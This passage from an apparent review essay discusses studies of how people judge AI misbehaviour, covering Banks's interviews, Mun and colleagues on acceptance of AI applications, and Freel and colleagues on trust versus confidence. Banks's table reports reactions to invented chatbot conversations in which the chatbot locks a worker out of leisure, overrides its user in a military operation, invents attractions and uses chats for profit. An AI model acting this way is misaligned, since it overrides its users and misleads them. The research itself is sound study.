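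Banks interviewed 28 people with varied jobs and views and asked what they considered bad behaviour by AI. Only about a third mentioned any when describing chatbots in general, but almost everyone gave an example when asked directly. They most often named false or unreliable information. Some of the complaints people made before the direct question were simply about AI being present. An educator said of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, "It pops up in places where I don't expect it and don't want it." This resembles the complaints about the noise of robot vacuums.

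Banks then showed participants seven invented conversations with a chatbot, each based on a different moral violation.

| What the chatbot did | Called it bad (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Advised someone to write a chaotic, illogical paper | 25 |
| Locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours | 21 |
| Won a suspicious coin-toss game that cost the user a donation | 20 |
| Went over its user's head in a military operation | 20 |
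| Demoralised a person who had asked for a confidence boost | 16 |
| Invented holiday attractions, such as a hotel inside a volcano | 15 |
| Revealed that it used the person's chats for its own improvement and profit | 6 |

Surprisingly, more people objected to useless writing advice than to cruelty toward someone who was already unhappy, even though the cruelty could cause more injury. This is partly because the writing advice had no redeeming feature, while some participants thought the military chatbot might have been putting safety first. The numbers also measure how many people called each behaviour bad, not how bad they thought it was, so a minor fault can rank high if nearly everyone agrees it is a fault.

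In six of the seven conversations, people complained that the chatbot had not done what the user asked, so in everyday speech "bad behaviour" covers failing at the task as well as side effects. The person who wanted a confidence boost, for example, got no encouragement and also felt worse. If researchers surveyed people only about how badly an AI system had behaved, the answers would mix task failures with side effects.

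The conversation about data use received the mildest reaction. Opinions among the 15 participants were mixed, and several thought the user should have expected it. In another study, smart speaker owners were less accepting of having recordings from their own homes stored permanently. The two studies asked different questions, but people may also find it easier to say that an imaginary user should have known better than to accept the same criticism themselves.

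Many participants blamed humans for what the chatbots did, including users who gave poor instructions and programmers who built the systems badly. One said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it." Participants blamed humans least for the illogical writing advice, perhaps because it looked like a malfunction. Banks's study had 28 participants, few of them conservative, and the conversations differed in many respects at once. Its results are therefore better for identifying what people might object to than for estimating how many would.

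### Costs, benefits and rules

People can think an effect is bad and still accept it because of the system's benefits. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether developers should build certain AI applications and whether they would use them. About half judged five jobs that AI might take over, from telemarketer to lawyer. The rest judged five personal health tools, from one that suggests tastier healthy food to one that gives medical advice. Participants explained each answer and said what would change their mind.

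Participants were more willing to accept AI in the health tools than in the jobs. Acceptance was lower for jobs that required more education and for tools that the EU's AI law rates as riskier, which suggests that potential severity matters even when nothing has yet gone wrong. People who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting.

In some explanations, people weighed costs and benefits, such as the time an AI application would save. In others, they applied a rule, such as that certain work needs a human's empathy. Rules were more common in explanations from people who rejected an application. The researchers used a language model to sort the explanations and checked its results against 100 that people had labelled.

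People who weigh harms against benefits should become more accepting as a harm becomes rarer or cheaper to repair, but people who apply a rule may not. This could be one reason why Waymo's crash figures reassure some people but not others, although Mun and colleagues did not ask about cars. People may also first decide that they dislike an application and then choose a rule to justify the dislike. In that case, a company that argued against the rule would not be addressing the reason they dislike the application.

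### From ratings to conduct

Most of these participants judged events that had not happened to them, and they lost nothing when the machine made a mistake. The "military operators" in the study by Freel and colleagues were people at computers earning $12 an hour, and no wrong label could endanger anyone. Freel and colleagues stress that trust requires some vulnerability, and that without it a person has only confidence in the system. By that standard, the ratings may measure confidence more than trust.

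Imagined events may also exaggerate the influence of whatever the researchers vary, because participants have little else to base their answer on. In the experiments on flattering chatbots, for example, effects were larger in imagined conflicts than in real ones. Someone reading about Jarvis has only a few sentences about a potato farm to go on, while a resident whose water was polluted would also know how the company had treated the neighbours, whether it apologised, and what the doctor said.

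Studies of whether people keep using a machine after it fails have had mixed results. Freel and colleagues cite an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues instead warned of algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Whether people keep using a machine presumably depends on their alternatives as well as their trust in it. They may drop it after one error if they can easily do the job without it, but keep it despite being unhappy with it if they would otherwise have to watch the engine all day.

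Many of Freel and colleagues' participants said they wanted a human to check the classifier's decisions. Saying this in an experiment takes no effort, but a user who has to answer a software agent's requests all day may feel differently about human checks.

Participants in an experiment usually can't change the machine or its surroundings. Muravyov and Cila argue that people outside the laboratory rearrange their surroundings to suit machines, as many owners of robot vacuums have done. An owner who has made these changes may report few problems and high trust, while a neighbour who hasn't may give up on the same model within a week.
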